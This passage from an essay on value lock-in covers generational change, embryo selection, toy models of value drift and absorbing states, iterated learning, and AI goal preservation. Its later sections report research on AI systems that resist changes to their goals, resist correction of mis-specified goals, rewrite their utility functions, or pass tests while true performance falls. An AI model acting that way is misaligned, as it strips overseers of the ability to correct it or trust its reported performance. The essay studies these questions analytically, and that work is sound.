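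The saying that science advances "one funeral at a time" is a version of the same idea, and economists have tested it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent American life scientists who died while still active. They compared 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived. After a death, the scientist's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison would suggest, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different literature and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers.

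Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. After a star's death, outsiders entered the field less where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. The study is good evidence that removing a dominant person can change a field's direction, but it doesn't show that old scientists refuse to change their minds. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies gave little support to the claim that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas, and they warn against applying their own results to sciences organised differently, such as particle physics.

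In a much larger 2026 study, Haochuan Cui and colleagues examined 12.5 million researchers who published between 1960 and 2020, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*. Older researchers produced less work that overturned earlier ideas, which Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, calls a "nostalgia effect". The study relied on an index that scores a paper as disruptive when later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects that index. Citation habits can change for many reasons, so the 452 deaths are better evidence, even though there are far fewer of them.

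Novelists seem to follow a similar pattern. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) found that authors' birth years accounted for 54.7% of the change over time across 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999.

On most subjects, generational replacement seems to cause more change than adults changing their minds, though the margin is uncertain and, in fiction, slim. A generation with full control over its children would therefore prevent much of the change in societies today, but not all of it. The shift on gay rights, one of the fastest moral changes in recent decades, came partly from adults changing the views they had grown up with. To prevent that kind of change, the controlling generation would also have to give its children values that withstand argument and fashion for a lifetime.

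### What parents can choose in 2026

Parents are still far from having full control. Fertility clinics have tested embryos for single-gene disorders such as cystic fibrosis since the early 1990s, and couples who use IVF can choose which embryo to implant based on the results. Some American companies now also sell polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate an embryo's later risk of common diseases. In 2025, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were also offering scores for intelligence. Britain allows clinics to select embryos only against serious conditions that its regulator has approved.

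Nobody sells a genetic score for honesty or piety, and a rough calculation suggests that one would achieve little. Suppose a score explained 5% of the differences between people in some trait of character, which is generous by present standards. A couple can choose only among their own embryos, and siblings' scores have only about half the variance found in the general population. Picking the highest scorer of five embryos would raise the trait by about 0.18 standard deviations on average, which would move an otherwise typical child to about the 57th percentile. With twenty embryos, it would be about the 62nd. In the model, this adds very little to d, and upbringing and strangers would still account for the rest.

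Editing could in principle go further, because it is not limited to the variants the parents carry. As of the end of 2025, the only children publicly known to have come from edited embryos were three in China. The scientist He Jiankui had tried to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. In the United States, Congress has used spending laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Private interest has still grown. In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive announced $30 million for research on heritable editing, a few months after three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

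Even if the law changed, scientists would not know what to edit. He targeted one gene with a well-understood role in infection. Differences in temperament involve thousands of variants, most with effects too small for anyone to have identified, and many of them affect other traits too. Temperament also differs from values. Two equally conscientious people can support opposite sides of a war, and which side they choose depends largely on where they grew up and whom they listened to. MacAskill expects near-complete control mainly because of designed beings such as AI systems, whose makers can influence their values directly through training.

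## When a series of redesigns reaches a final state

People who can set their successors' values directly still need a way to choose those values, even if it is only "make them like us". We can treat this as a rule that turns one generation's values into the next generation's, and ask what happens when every generation applies it.

The halfway rule has a fixed point at 6. A lineage that enters an *absorbing state* never leaves it, whatever accidents or rebellions follow. If parents sometimes make mistakes, 6 is not absorbing, because one child who turns out at 7 takes the lineage away from it. In a cycle, such as the one between strict and lax families, the same values keep coming back and none lasts.

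A lineage can also approach a *limit* that it never reaches. Under the halfway rule, a family that starts at 10 is at 6.004 after ten generations, and no later generation is at exactly 6. The remaining gap hardly matters in practice. However, slowing change does not always mean that values will settle. If each generation raises the number by half as much as the one before (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on), the total rise never exceeds 2. If the rises are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total passes 7 within a thousand generations and has no upper limit.

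### Parents and an anchor

One equation covers most of the toy examples so far:

v(n+1) = a·v(n) + (1 − a)·c.

Here v(n) is the value in generation n, and *a* is the weight that parents' own values get. The number *c* is an anchor that stays the same from one generation to the next. It might stand for inborn human temperament, a scripture that every generation rereads, or the habits that a training method gives to every AI system. The halfway rule has a = 1/2 and c = 6. The alternating families have a = −1 and c = 5, because their children end up as far from 5 as the parents were, on the other side. After n generations, the distance from the anchor is

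v(n) − c = aⁿ·(v(0) − c).

If *a* lies between 0 and 1, this distance shrinks towards zero and the lineage converges to *c*. The founders' influence can last a long time. It halves in about seven generations if *a* is 0.9, and in 69 if *a* is 0.99, which is roughly 1,700 years for humans. But the founders only affect how long the lineage takes to reach *c*, and if *c* comes from biology, nobody chose the values it settles on.

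If *a* is exactly 1, the anchor has no effect and children copy their parents. Every value is then a fixed point, and Lewis's dominant age sets the values of all later generations, provided nobody makes a mistake. Random mistakes cause value drift, in which the lineage follows a *random walk* and nothing pulls it back toward its starting point. If each generation misses by one point, up or down, the typical distance from the start is about 10 points after 100 generations and 100 points after 10,000.

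The founders still matter on average. In a note to *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney imagines that the quality of a society's moral values follows such a walk. If someone moves the society from +2 to +3, its expected position at every later date is one step better than it would otherwise have been. But the society soon moves again, so it does not stay at +3, or even above +2.

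When *a* is below 1, random mistakes also keep the values scattering around *c* instead of settling there. With mistakes of one point, the typical distance from *c* levels off at about 1.2 points if *a* is 0.5 and about 7 points if *a* is 0.99. The spread of likely values converges to what probability theorists call a *stationary distribution*, but any single lineage keeps moving within it.

If *a* is greater than 1, each generation exaggerates any difference from the anchor. Take a = 1.1 and c = 5. Parents at exactly 5 have children at 5, so 5 is still a fixed point, but a lineage that starts at 5.01 passes 10 within 66 generations, and one that starts at 4.99 falls below 0 just as fast. A starting difference too small to notice determines which extreme the descendants reach. The self-amplifying benevolence that Jordan expects might behave like this until it reached a maximum, if it has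 one.

A generation with full control over its children could change *a* and *c* as well as *v*, for example by making its descendants copy more faithfully. The equation would then no longer be a fixed rule, so we need an argument that works without one.

### Why some generation might make the last choice

Suppose that an absorbing state exists and that every generation has at least a small probability ε of entering it, whatever earlier generations did. The first generation avoids it with probability at most 1 − ε. If it does, the second also avoids it with probability at most 1 − ε, and so on. The chance that n generations in a row avoid it is therefore at most

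(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a lineage has a 1% chance (ε) of entering the final state in each generation, the chance that it has not yet done so is about 37% after 100 generations and 0.004% after 1,000. This chance approaches zero for any constant ε above zero, so the lineage is certain to enter the state eventually. Finnveden and colleagues use the same form of argument, with years in place of generations, to conclude that society will probably settle.

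The same arithmetic counted against Lewis earlier, when the small risk was that of losing the founders' values. Here it makes a permanent end state more likely. People who want to keep the future open have to succeed in every generation, because a single generation can close it permanently. That generation could do so by mistake, since an absorbing state is just as hard to leave when people enter it unintentionally.

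The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this reasoning in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He considers a civilisation that repeatedly collapses and recovers. If each cycle might end in extinction or in a breakthrough to a "posthuman" condition, the pattern will eventually break with probability one, unless the chance of a break in each cycle falls to zero fast enough. He thinks a long plateau could be more durable than this cycle, because a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers might preserve itself. Bostrom uses "posthuman" to mean a level of technology or wealth that radically changes the human condition, which doesn't require altering human nature. So even if his argument is right, it does not show that our descendants' minds will stop being human-like.

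The argument also doesn't determine which state the lineage ends in. Suppose obedience is scored from 0 to 10 and moves one point up or down each generation with equal probability, and a lineage that reaches either end stays there permanently. A lineage that starts at 7 has a 70% chance of ending at 10 and a 30% chance of ending at 0, and takes 21 generations on average to reach one of them. The founders set these odds, but chance determines the outcome, so values can become permanently fixed without anyone having been the master of later generations in Lewis's sense.

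### Shrinking risks and locks that open

The weak point is the assumption that the risk never drops below some fixed ε. Suppose that the risk in generation n is 1/(n+1)², which is 1/4 for the first generation, 1/9 for the second and 1/16 for the third. The chance of getting through the first n generations is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)),

which approaches 1/2. Every generation runs some risk, and yet half of all such lineages never enter the absorbing state. Most of the danger comes early. A lineage that gets through the first ten generations has an 11 in 12 chance of staying open for ever.

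It matters how quickly the risk falls. If generation n has a risk of 1/(n+1), the chance of getting through the first n generations is also 1/(n+1), which goes to zero as n grows. In general, the lineage has some chance of avoiding the state forever if and only if the risks add up to a finite total and no generation is certain to enter it.

We know that the risk has changed in the past. Humans have gone through about 12,000 generations without values becoming permanently fixed worldwide. If the risk had been even 0.1% per generation, the chance of this would have been about six in a million. The argument therefore depends on new technology raising the risk and then keeping it high. Some of the technologies that make lock-in possible might also help people notice it coming and prevent it, so the risk could peak and fall. But if the risk stays low only because every later generation guards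 against lock-in, then every generation must want to do so, and that permanent desire is itself close to being a locked-in value.

The calculation also follows a single line of descent. If each open society has a 1% chance of locking itself in and otherwise founds two new open societies, any one line will almost certainly lock in eventually. But there is about a 99% chance that some open societies will always exist, because they multiply much faster than they lock in. This holds only if there is unlimited room for new societies and locked-in neighbours leave them alone.

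The argument fails in another way if people or events can reopen a locked state. If an open society locks with probability ε per generation and a locked one reopens with probability r, then in the long run it spends a share

ε/(ε + r)

of its time locked. With ε at 1% and r at 0.1%, the share is 91%, and each locked period lasts 1,000 generations on average. For everyone living in one of these periods, the values might as well be permanent. But no period is the last, and each could fix different values from the one before.

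Tarsney calls outside events that undo a lasting state "exogenous nullifying events" (explained in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper). An invasion or a natural disaster might reopen a society whose own members would never have changed it. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill thinks that a single dominant power or weapons technology that permanently favours defenders could remove the threat from outsiders. A civilisation that had already discovered nearly everything would also face no more upheavals from new inventions. These developments might make r very small, but the argument for a final state needs r to be zero or to shrink fast enough that the later risks of reopening add up to a finite total.

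### Extinction as the other final state

Extinction is also an absorbing state, at least for the lineage that dies out. If each generation has a 1% chance of lock-in and a 0.5% chance of extinction, and the two never happen together, the chance of one or the other is 1.5% per generation. Lock-in comes first two times in three. The chance that neither has happened after 100 generations is about 22%.

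The result depends heavily on guessed probabilities. Bostrom quotes an estimate by the philosopher John Leslie that humanity has a 30% chance of not surviving the next five centuries. Spread evenly over twenty generations, that is about a 1.8% chance of extinction per generation. If the chance of lock-in is 1% per generation, lock-in would come before extinction only about 36% of the time. Bostrom points out that Leslie's figure rests partly on a controversial argument, and nobody has data for estimating the rate of lock-in.

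Extinction can also follow lock-in. If the locked society still faces a 0.5% risk of extinction each generation, it lasts 200 generations on average and then dies out, so extinction is the only truly absorbing state in the model. To last indefinitely, a lock-in has to protect its holders from every kind of disaster as well as from changes of mind. Bostrom gives reasons why the risk of extinction might fall sharply after the next few centuries, including settlement of other planets and planning by superintelligent machines. If he is right, a society that locks in after that point could last far longer than one that locks in before it.

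### Chains of learners

The rules so far have been invented, but psychologists have studied a more realistic one, *iterated learning*, in which each person learns something by watching the previous person and then becomes the example for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved where such a chain ends if the learners are Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible answers before seeing any evidence, and uses Bayes' rule to revise them. Griffiths and Kalish were mainly interested in language, but they expected their conclusions to apply to legends, religious concepts and social norms too.

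Suppose a child is deciding whether to value obedience or independence, and starts with a 60% probability on obedience. The child sees the parent act once, and the act reflects the parent's true value 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of obedience rises to 93% if the act looks obedient and falls to 14% if it looks independent. The child then adopts obedience with that probability and acts once in front of their own child.

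| Generation | Chance of obedience if the founder was obedient | Chance of obedience if the founder was independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 85% | 22% |
| 2 | 76% | 36% |
| 5 | 64% | 54% |
| 10 | 60% | 59% |

Both chains converge to 60%, the prior that all the learners share. The percentages follow the earlier equation, with *a* at about 0.63 and the prior as the anchor *c*.

To see why the prior is the resting place, suppose that the parent's value already had a 60% chance of being obedience. The child's conclusions, averaged over everything the child might see, would then also come to 60%. In symbols, with h for the value and d for the behaviour the child observes,

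Σ P(h | d)·P(d) = P(h),

where the sum runs over all possible d. So the process leaves the prior unchanged. From any other start, the chain moves towards it. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the founder's behaviour is only one piece of information, while the prior has an effect again at every step.

The 60% is a stationary distribution, so each lineage keeps switching between obedience and independence. In the example, runs of obedience last about seven generations on average, and runs of independence last between four and five. In a large population where each child learns from a random adult, the share of obedient people settles at 60%, even though individual families keep switching.

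### What the theorem requires

Griffiths and Kalish assume that all learners have the same prior, learn in the same way, and know how behaviour reflects values. They also assume that learners sample, meaning that they adopt each value with the probability they assign to it. It must also be possible for the chain to get from any value to any other. If parents' behaviour revealed their values perfectly, each value would be what Griffiths and Kalish call a "sink", and the chain would stay at the founder's value.

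Better evidence slows convergence but doesn't change the final state, unless the evidence is perfect. The founder's influence takes about one and a half generations to halve if the child sees one act, and about 21 if the child sees five. More complicated systems of belief also take longer to converge. Rafferty, Griffiths and Klein, whose abstract appears in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, showed that a language with n yes-or-no features converges in a number of generations that grows no faster than n log n. A culture with thousands of features could therefore keep traces of its founders for a very long time.

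The traces can be permanent if each learner gets more evidence than the last. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) analyses when a chain's expected value stays close to its starting point. In one case, learners have a bell-curve prior and receive noisy measurements. If the prior is as spread out as the noise and each learner gets one measurement, the learner's estimate lies on average halfway between the teacher's value and the centre of the prior, which is the halfway rule again. But if the nth learner gets n(n + 2) measurements, which is 3 for the first, 8 for the second and 10,200 for the hundredth, then on average half of the founder's difference from the centre of the prior remains permanently.

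Learners who always pick the most probable answer also reach a final state that differs from their prior. Suppose that half of what parents do looks the same whichever value they hold, and the other half indicates their value correctly 90% of the time. A child who sees an uninformative act picks the value that the prior favors. Griffiths and Kalish's formula gives obedience a long-run probability of about 92%, whether its prior probability was 51% or 89%. A slight bias toward a value can therefore make it nearly universal if all learners share that bias.

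Real people don't all share a prior, which may be the most important difference between actual societies and the theorem's assumptions. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated chains in which 95% of learners had no bias about following a rule and 5% were strongly in favour of it. Averaging their priors would give about 52% rule-following, but the chains reached almost 80% because the unbiased learners adapted to what they saw, while the committed ones hardly did. When the learners picked the most probable answer, nearly everyone ended up following the rule. A generation that wanted to influence its distant descendants might therefore do better by making a few people in every generation very stubborn than by making everyone slightly biased.

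The theorem also leaves out the outside world. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) shows that a chain needs fresh, informative observations to keep learning about the world, even if it passes beliefs along accurately. Navarro and colleagues describe earlier work in which learners' language also depended on the things they were talking about, and those chains ended closer to what the world supported. Whether moral reflection could guide values in the same way is a separate question, but even if it could, the founders' opinions would still lose their influence.

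### Do real chains forget where they started?

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes an experiment in which each person learned a mathematical relationship from the previous person's answers. Within one to four generations, their answers converged on an upward-sloping straight line, whatever relationship the first person had seen.

Guo and colleagues tried something similar with language models, training each generation on text from the one before. They started all ten generations from the same base model so that each had the same built-in biases, and measured how systematically sentence form followed meaning. Chains that began with ordinary text ended at 0.31, while those that began with artificially regular text fell from 0.52 to 0.33. The structure lasted only when another model selected the passages that communicated best, so selection from outside the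 chain can change where the chain ends up. These results concern grammar over ten generations, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners.

The experiments closest to values are in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*. Participants imagined being "Glerks", who live on an island, and wrote what they would teach a child or, in one version, an adult newcomer. As the lessons passed along the chain, people described less, gave more orders, and rated things as more forbidden and punishable. So teaching alone can push norms in a consistent direction that nobody planned. However, the experiments don't show whether societies that begin with opposite norms would end up with the same ones.

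### Why this counts against path dependence

Under Griffiths and Kalish's conditions, the first generation's beliefs have no effect in the long run. If a dominant age taught its children its own doctrines but left their way of learning unchanged, those doctrines would fade over later generations. Two dominant ages with opposite doctrines would eventually have descendants with the same mixture of beliefs. In a Pólya urn, by contrast, the early draws have a lasting effect.

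The theorem applies to teachers, but Lewis was worried about designers, who can change the prior itself by altering inherited temperament or by choosing the base model from which a company trains all its later systems. Suppose designers in the thirtieth century raise the prior for obedience from 60% to 95%, and their descendants inherit it exactly. The long-run share of obedient people then rises to 95%, whatever anyone teaches. The founders' choice of prior lasts as long as later generations leave it alone. If they keep redesigning it, the learners no longer share a prior and the theorem doesn't apply. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that never return to an earlier design, and sees no reason to expect the mix of designs to converge to a fixed distribution.

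## Whether designers would keep their own values in their successors

According to a well-known argument in AI research, designers who inherited the founders' values would choose to pass them on. A designer who wants more of something should usually expect to get more of it from a successor that also wants it than from one that wants something else. So, judged by the designer's present values, the best successor is one that shares them. That successor will judge its own successor the same way, and so on down the lineage.

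In a conference talk in March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro said he expected almost every sufficiently powerful AI system to foresee the dangers of having its goals changed and to guard them (transcript in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009). He imagined an AI system that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It would then do more harm to books than a system that had never cared about them.

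The same reasoning applies to people. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander retells a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, even for a million dollars, because he does not want anyone to die, although he would be content with the result once he had taken the pill.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A system might have a strange goal that refers to its own stored goals, or it might delete parts of its goals to save memory. The third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is that a system in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge and show its rivals the change to deter them from attacking. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a company's products, and a defeated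 one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. He thinks such cases are rare. They might be more common among many rival lineages, which would have each other to bargain with or fear, than under Lewis's single group of Conditioners.

### Three ways to judge a new goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases where it fails. At each step, their agent acts and can also replace its *utility function*, the rule that scores what happens from 0 to 1. It adds up the scores it expects, multiplying each by a discount factor γ (a number below 1) once for every step it has to wait.

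Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program whose utility function gives 1 for a win. The program finds a bug that lets it replace this function with one that always gives 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future, and they define three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future event with the utility function it will have at the time. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future moves as if rewriting itself would not affect them. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and it correctly predicts how the rewrite would change its play.

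Suppose γ is 0.9, and the program wins 60% of its games now but would win only 10% if it stopped caring about the result. Counting from the next game, the three agents would value their options like this:

| Agent | Keep the chess goal | Switch to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the switch, which Everitt and colleagues prove is always an optimal choice for it. They warn that afterwards it might care only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores. The ignorant agent has no reason to prefer either option, so it could ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its current goal.

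Their main theorem concerns realistic agents that start out choosing perfectly. Every later version of such an agent will act as well, judged by the *original* utility function, as the original version would have. The proof goes one step at a time. If a possible successor would act worse in some situation the agent thinks could arise, choosing it lowers the agent's expected score today, so a perfect agent chooses another. The one it chooses is therefore also perfect by the original standard, and the same reasoning applies to the next successor. Harmless changes, such as making the code run faster, are still allowed.

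In 2012, Bill Hibbard proved a weaker result, that in at least one optimal plan the agent never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is true even of ignorant agents, which rate other plans that would wreck them just as highly. The 2016 theorem is more useful because it covers every optimal plan a realistic agent might follow.

A lineage of perfect realistic agents therefore passes on its values unchanged, like the exact copiers in the earlier equation. This supplies the premise Lewis's argument needed, that later designers will not change the values they inherit.

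The theorem applies to bad goals as well as good ones. If the founders specified the goal wrongly and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. The theorem does not rule out other kinds of cheating, either. The chess program could tamper with the board so that it reported wins, because that would change what the program observes without changing its goal. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which actions will modify it, but real systems might have to learn this by trial and error.

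### Small mistakes and impatience

No real designer chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model but let the first agent's choice fall short of the best one by up to a small amount ε. By step t, the later versions could be losing as much as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

of the value still attainable, judged by the original goal. The second term is the most that any agent could score, so reaching it means losing everything.

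The losses can grow because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step t counts today as only γ^(t−1)·δ, so an agent that can overlook anything smaller than ε today can overlook a much larger loss later. Let γ be 0.9, which makes the highest possible score 10, and let ε be 0.1, or 1% of that. The possible loss is about 0.26 at step 10, 1.25 at step 25, and the full 10 by step 45. Founders who gave each generation nine-tenths of the weight of the one before could therefore approve a design that worked well for 44 generations and then failed completely, and they would count this as an error of less than 1%. More patient founders would put off the earliest possible total failure. With γ at 0.99 and the same 1% error, it could not come until about step 460.

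Other flaws do not compound in this way. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that always choose the option they judge best, but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too much impatience. These agents lose no more than they would if they could not modify themselves. With γ at 0.9 and a utility function that is off by at most 0.01 per step, the loss never exceeds 0.2, however many times the agent rewrites itself. This is because the agent keeps choosing well by its nearly correct standard and rejects any successor that would do worse by it.

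All of these figures are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite any part of itself at any step and that nobody ever corrects it. They also assume a limit on how much it can score per step, constant exponential discounting with no end date, a clear boundary between the agent and the world, and goals that neither reward nor punish rewriting itself. Random errors might be much less harmful than the carefully chosen ones that produce the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues suggest that human correction, or a finite horizon without discounting, could give more hopeful results. But they show that Everitt and colleagues' theorem holds only if the agent chooses perfectly, so the values of founders who are merely very good at choosing are not guaranteed to survive.

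### Trusting a successor as capable as oneself

A realistic agent has to predict what its successor will do, which is hard if the successor is cleverer. A beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's next move, but can expect it to be good. Designers would need a similar reason to trust their successors in general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, calls the study of this problem *Vingean reflection*. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announces a paper on it by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

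In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether a system's trust in its successor could be based on proof. They called their subject *tiling agents*, because a design that approves of copies of itself can repeat like tiles on a floor. Suppose a cautious system acts only after proving from a set of axioms S that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor with the same rule and axioms. It cannot check each of the successor's actions in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that any action S proves safe really is safe.

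A theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits how far a proof system can trust its own proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a system S can prove "if S proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. Suppose S could prove "if S proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since S can also prove that 0 and 1 differ, it could prove that it never proves 0 = 1. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system with enough arithmetic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) derives the same contradiction from a similar demand that an agent vouch for its own proofs.

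The system could still approve a successor with weaker axioms, but a lineage that relied on this would be able to prove less with each generation instead of improving.

Löb's theorem is an obstacle to certainty about a successor, but people trust their children and colleagues without proof. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to prove that certain agents would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. These agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which roughly means that they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. In the most realistic version of the result, an agent needs to know only what rule it will follow later, not what it will do.

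The assumptions are strong. The agent must know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you have found it. Each modification may change only one of the agent's responses, and it may not force any further modifications. That rules out the case Lewis's argument depends on, a long series in which each redesign leads to the next. Demski and colleagues expect to loosen this restriction considerably, but not to remove it.

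*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) also tries to get round the problem, using logics of knowledge and belief in which Löb's theorem causes no trouble. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the theorem as an obstacle to fully certifying a successor, and suggests approximate trust over a limited period instead.

Designers could use an automatic test instead of trusting their own judgement, but no such test can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if the candidates can be any program. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* by constructing a candidate that runs the test on itself, then behaves badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. A randomised test is also impossible, even if it only has to be right two-thirds of the time.

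However, a test can be safe if it is allowed to reject some good candidates, and in the extreme case it can reject them all. Designers could also settle for proving only particular properties of a system. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes requiring a self-modifying system to supply a proof with each change so that people can still establish such properties. Designers who care more about keeping their values than about improving their successors can therefore refuse any change they cannot verify. If every generation does that, redesign stops and the values stay as they are. Those who care more about improvement, or who fear falling behind a rival, will have to risk some changes they cannot verify.

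### A series in which everyone approves

Suppose each generation accepts a successor only if it is at least 95% similar to itself. This sounds strict. Think of a generation's values as a long list of commitments, and suppose each successor keeps 95% of whatever remains of the founders' list and loses the rest at random. The share of the original list left after n steps is

0.95ⁿ,

which is about 49% after 14 steps and 10% after 45. Every generation has approved its successor, and the last one has little in common with the first.

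This result assumes that the losses are independent. If only the same 5% of values ever changes, such as musical taste, the descendants keep the other 95% of the founders' values forever. If each generation drops a new 5% of the founders' original values, none are left after 20 generations. Nobody has long enough records of deliberate redesign to know which case is closest to the truth. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, treats the persistence of goals over long series of updates as an open question.

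A series of small changes could also turn Gandhi into a murderer. In Alexander's version, someone offers him a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. He could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he decides to take five pills and stop. But the Gandhi who then decides whether to take a sixth has only 95% of the original's pacifism, and he is comfortable going down to 90%. At 90%, he is comfortable with 85%, and eventually he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

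Gandhi goes wrong by judging only the next version of himself. A realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense would not make this mistake, because it would predict what the later Gandhis would choose and count the resulting deaths before deciding whether to take the first pill. Designers might make the same mistake as Gandhi if they cannot see past their immediate successors, or if they discount the distant future as Tětek and colleagues' agents do.

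Designers may also be measuring the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the score on a limited test and lowers the true score. Suppose a system can do 50 of the 100 tasks on a test and 900 tasks that the test leaves out. If each update adds one test task and loses ten of the others, after 50 updates the system has a perfect test score but can do only 400 of the 900.

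An obvious remedy for gradual drift is to compare every successor with the first generation. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language model that repeatedly revises its work, measuring drift from the initial model and stopping when it passes a threshold. If every successor had to be at least 90% similar to the first generation, the check would allow two of the random 5% losses described above, which would leave 90.25%, but block a third, which would leave 85.7%.

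The check works only while people keep using it. They need an accurate record of the founders' values, and they must still care what the founders thought. If that concern is like any other value, with a 5% chance of disappearing in each generation, it lasts 20 generations on average. To make the check last, the founders would have to protect the wish to apply it much better than they protect their other values.

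They could also leave enforcement to someone else. Alexander suggests that Gandhi give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a similar example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman expects to inherit large estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask, and she has to decide whether her promise to the young man still binds her.

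The nobleman stops his later self from acting on his new values, but he doesn't stop his values from changing. Founders who could not control what their descendants valued might still restrict what their descendants do in the same way, but they would need a guardian who does not change along with them. The nobleman needs his wife to keep her word for a few decades. Over a hundred generations, the guardians would need successors, whose values could also change.

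### Do human beings fit the argument?

The theorems are about agents with a single, consistent utility function. Omohundro thinks self-improving systems will come to have one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis could keep travelling between the three, spending money on every trip. But people live with conflicting values all their lives. A father who prizes both obedience and independence cannot simply pass on "his values" to his daughter, since he has to decide how much of each she should have, and he might decide differently next year.

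Groups of designers have the same difficulty. Suppose half the founders rate obedience at 2 and half at 8, and they agree to make all their children rate it at 5. If the children preserve their own values perfectly, every later generation will also rate it at 5, which none of the founders did.

People sometimes want their values to change. In Jordan's example, a chocolate lover would gladly use a technology that removed the liking. In another thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder. Both judge the change by their current values, which include their hopes about what sort of person to become. The goal-preservation argument can handle such cases if we apply it to a person's values as a whole rather than to each desire separately.

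Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes an agent's utility function, a realistic agent may modify itself to stop learning, because it expects that learning would lead its future self to pursue something it does not value now. This conflict does not arise if the agent's aim stays fixed and it learns only how to achieve it. For example, a mother who wants her son to flourish can learn that he would be happier as a carpenter than as a doctor without changing her aim. But if she wants him to keep her faith and suspects that university would weaken it, she has a reason to keep him at home.

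Some human parents want their children to share their values. Bisin and Verdier model such parents as having "imperfect empathy", meaning that they judge their children's choices by their own preferences, much as a realistic agent judges its successors by its current values. Other parents want above all for their children to think for themselves. If they had full control over their children's values, goal preservation would lead them to pass on open-mindedness, and their descendants' other values could go on changing indefinitely.

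Such a lineage might still become closed to correction by accident. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an AI system that modifies itself can keep performing well in the short term while later corrections have less and less effect on it. Parents could make a similar mistake, for example by choosing a calm, confident temperament for their children without realising that it also made the children hard to persuade.

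Open-minded people may listen to a good argument for becoming closed-minded, but if it persuades them, they will have little reason to listen to arguments for changing back. Closed-mindedness is therefore close to an absorbing state, meaning one that is never left once entered. Perhaps only a mistake in copying values to a successor would end it.

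## What could make values impossible to change

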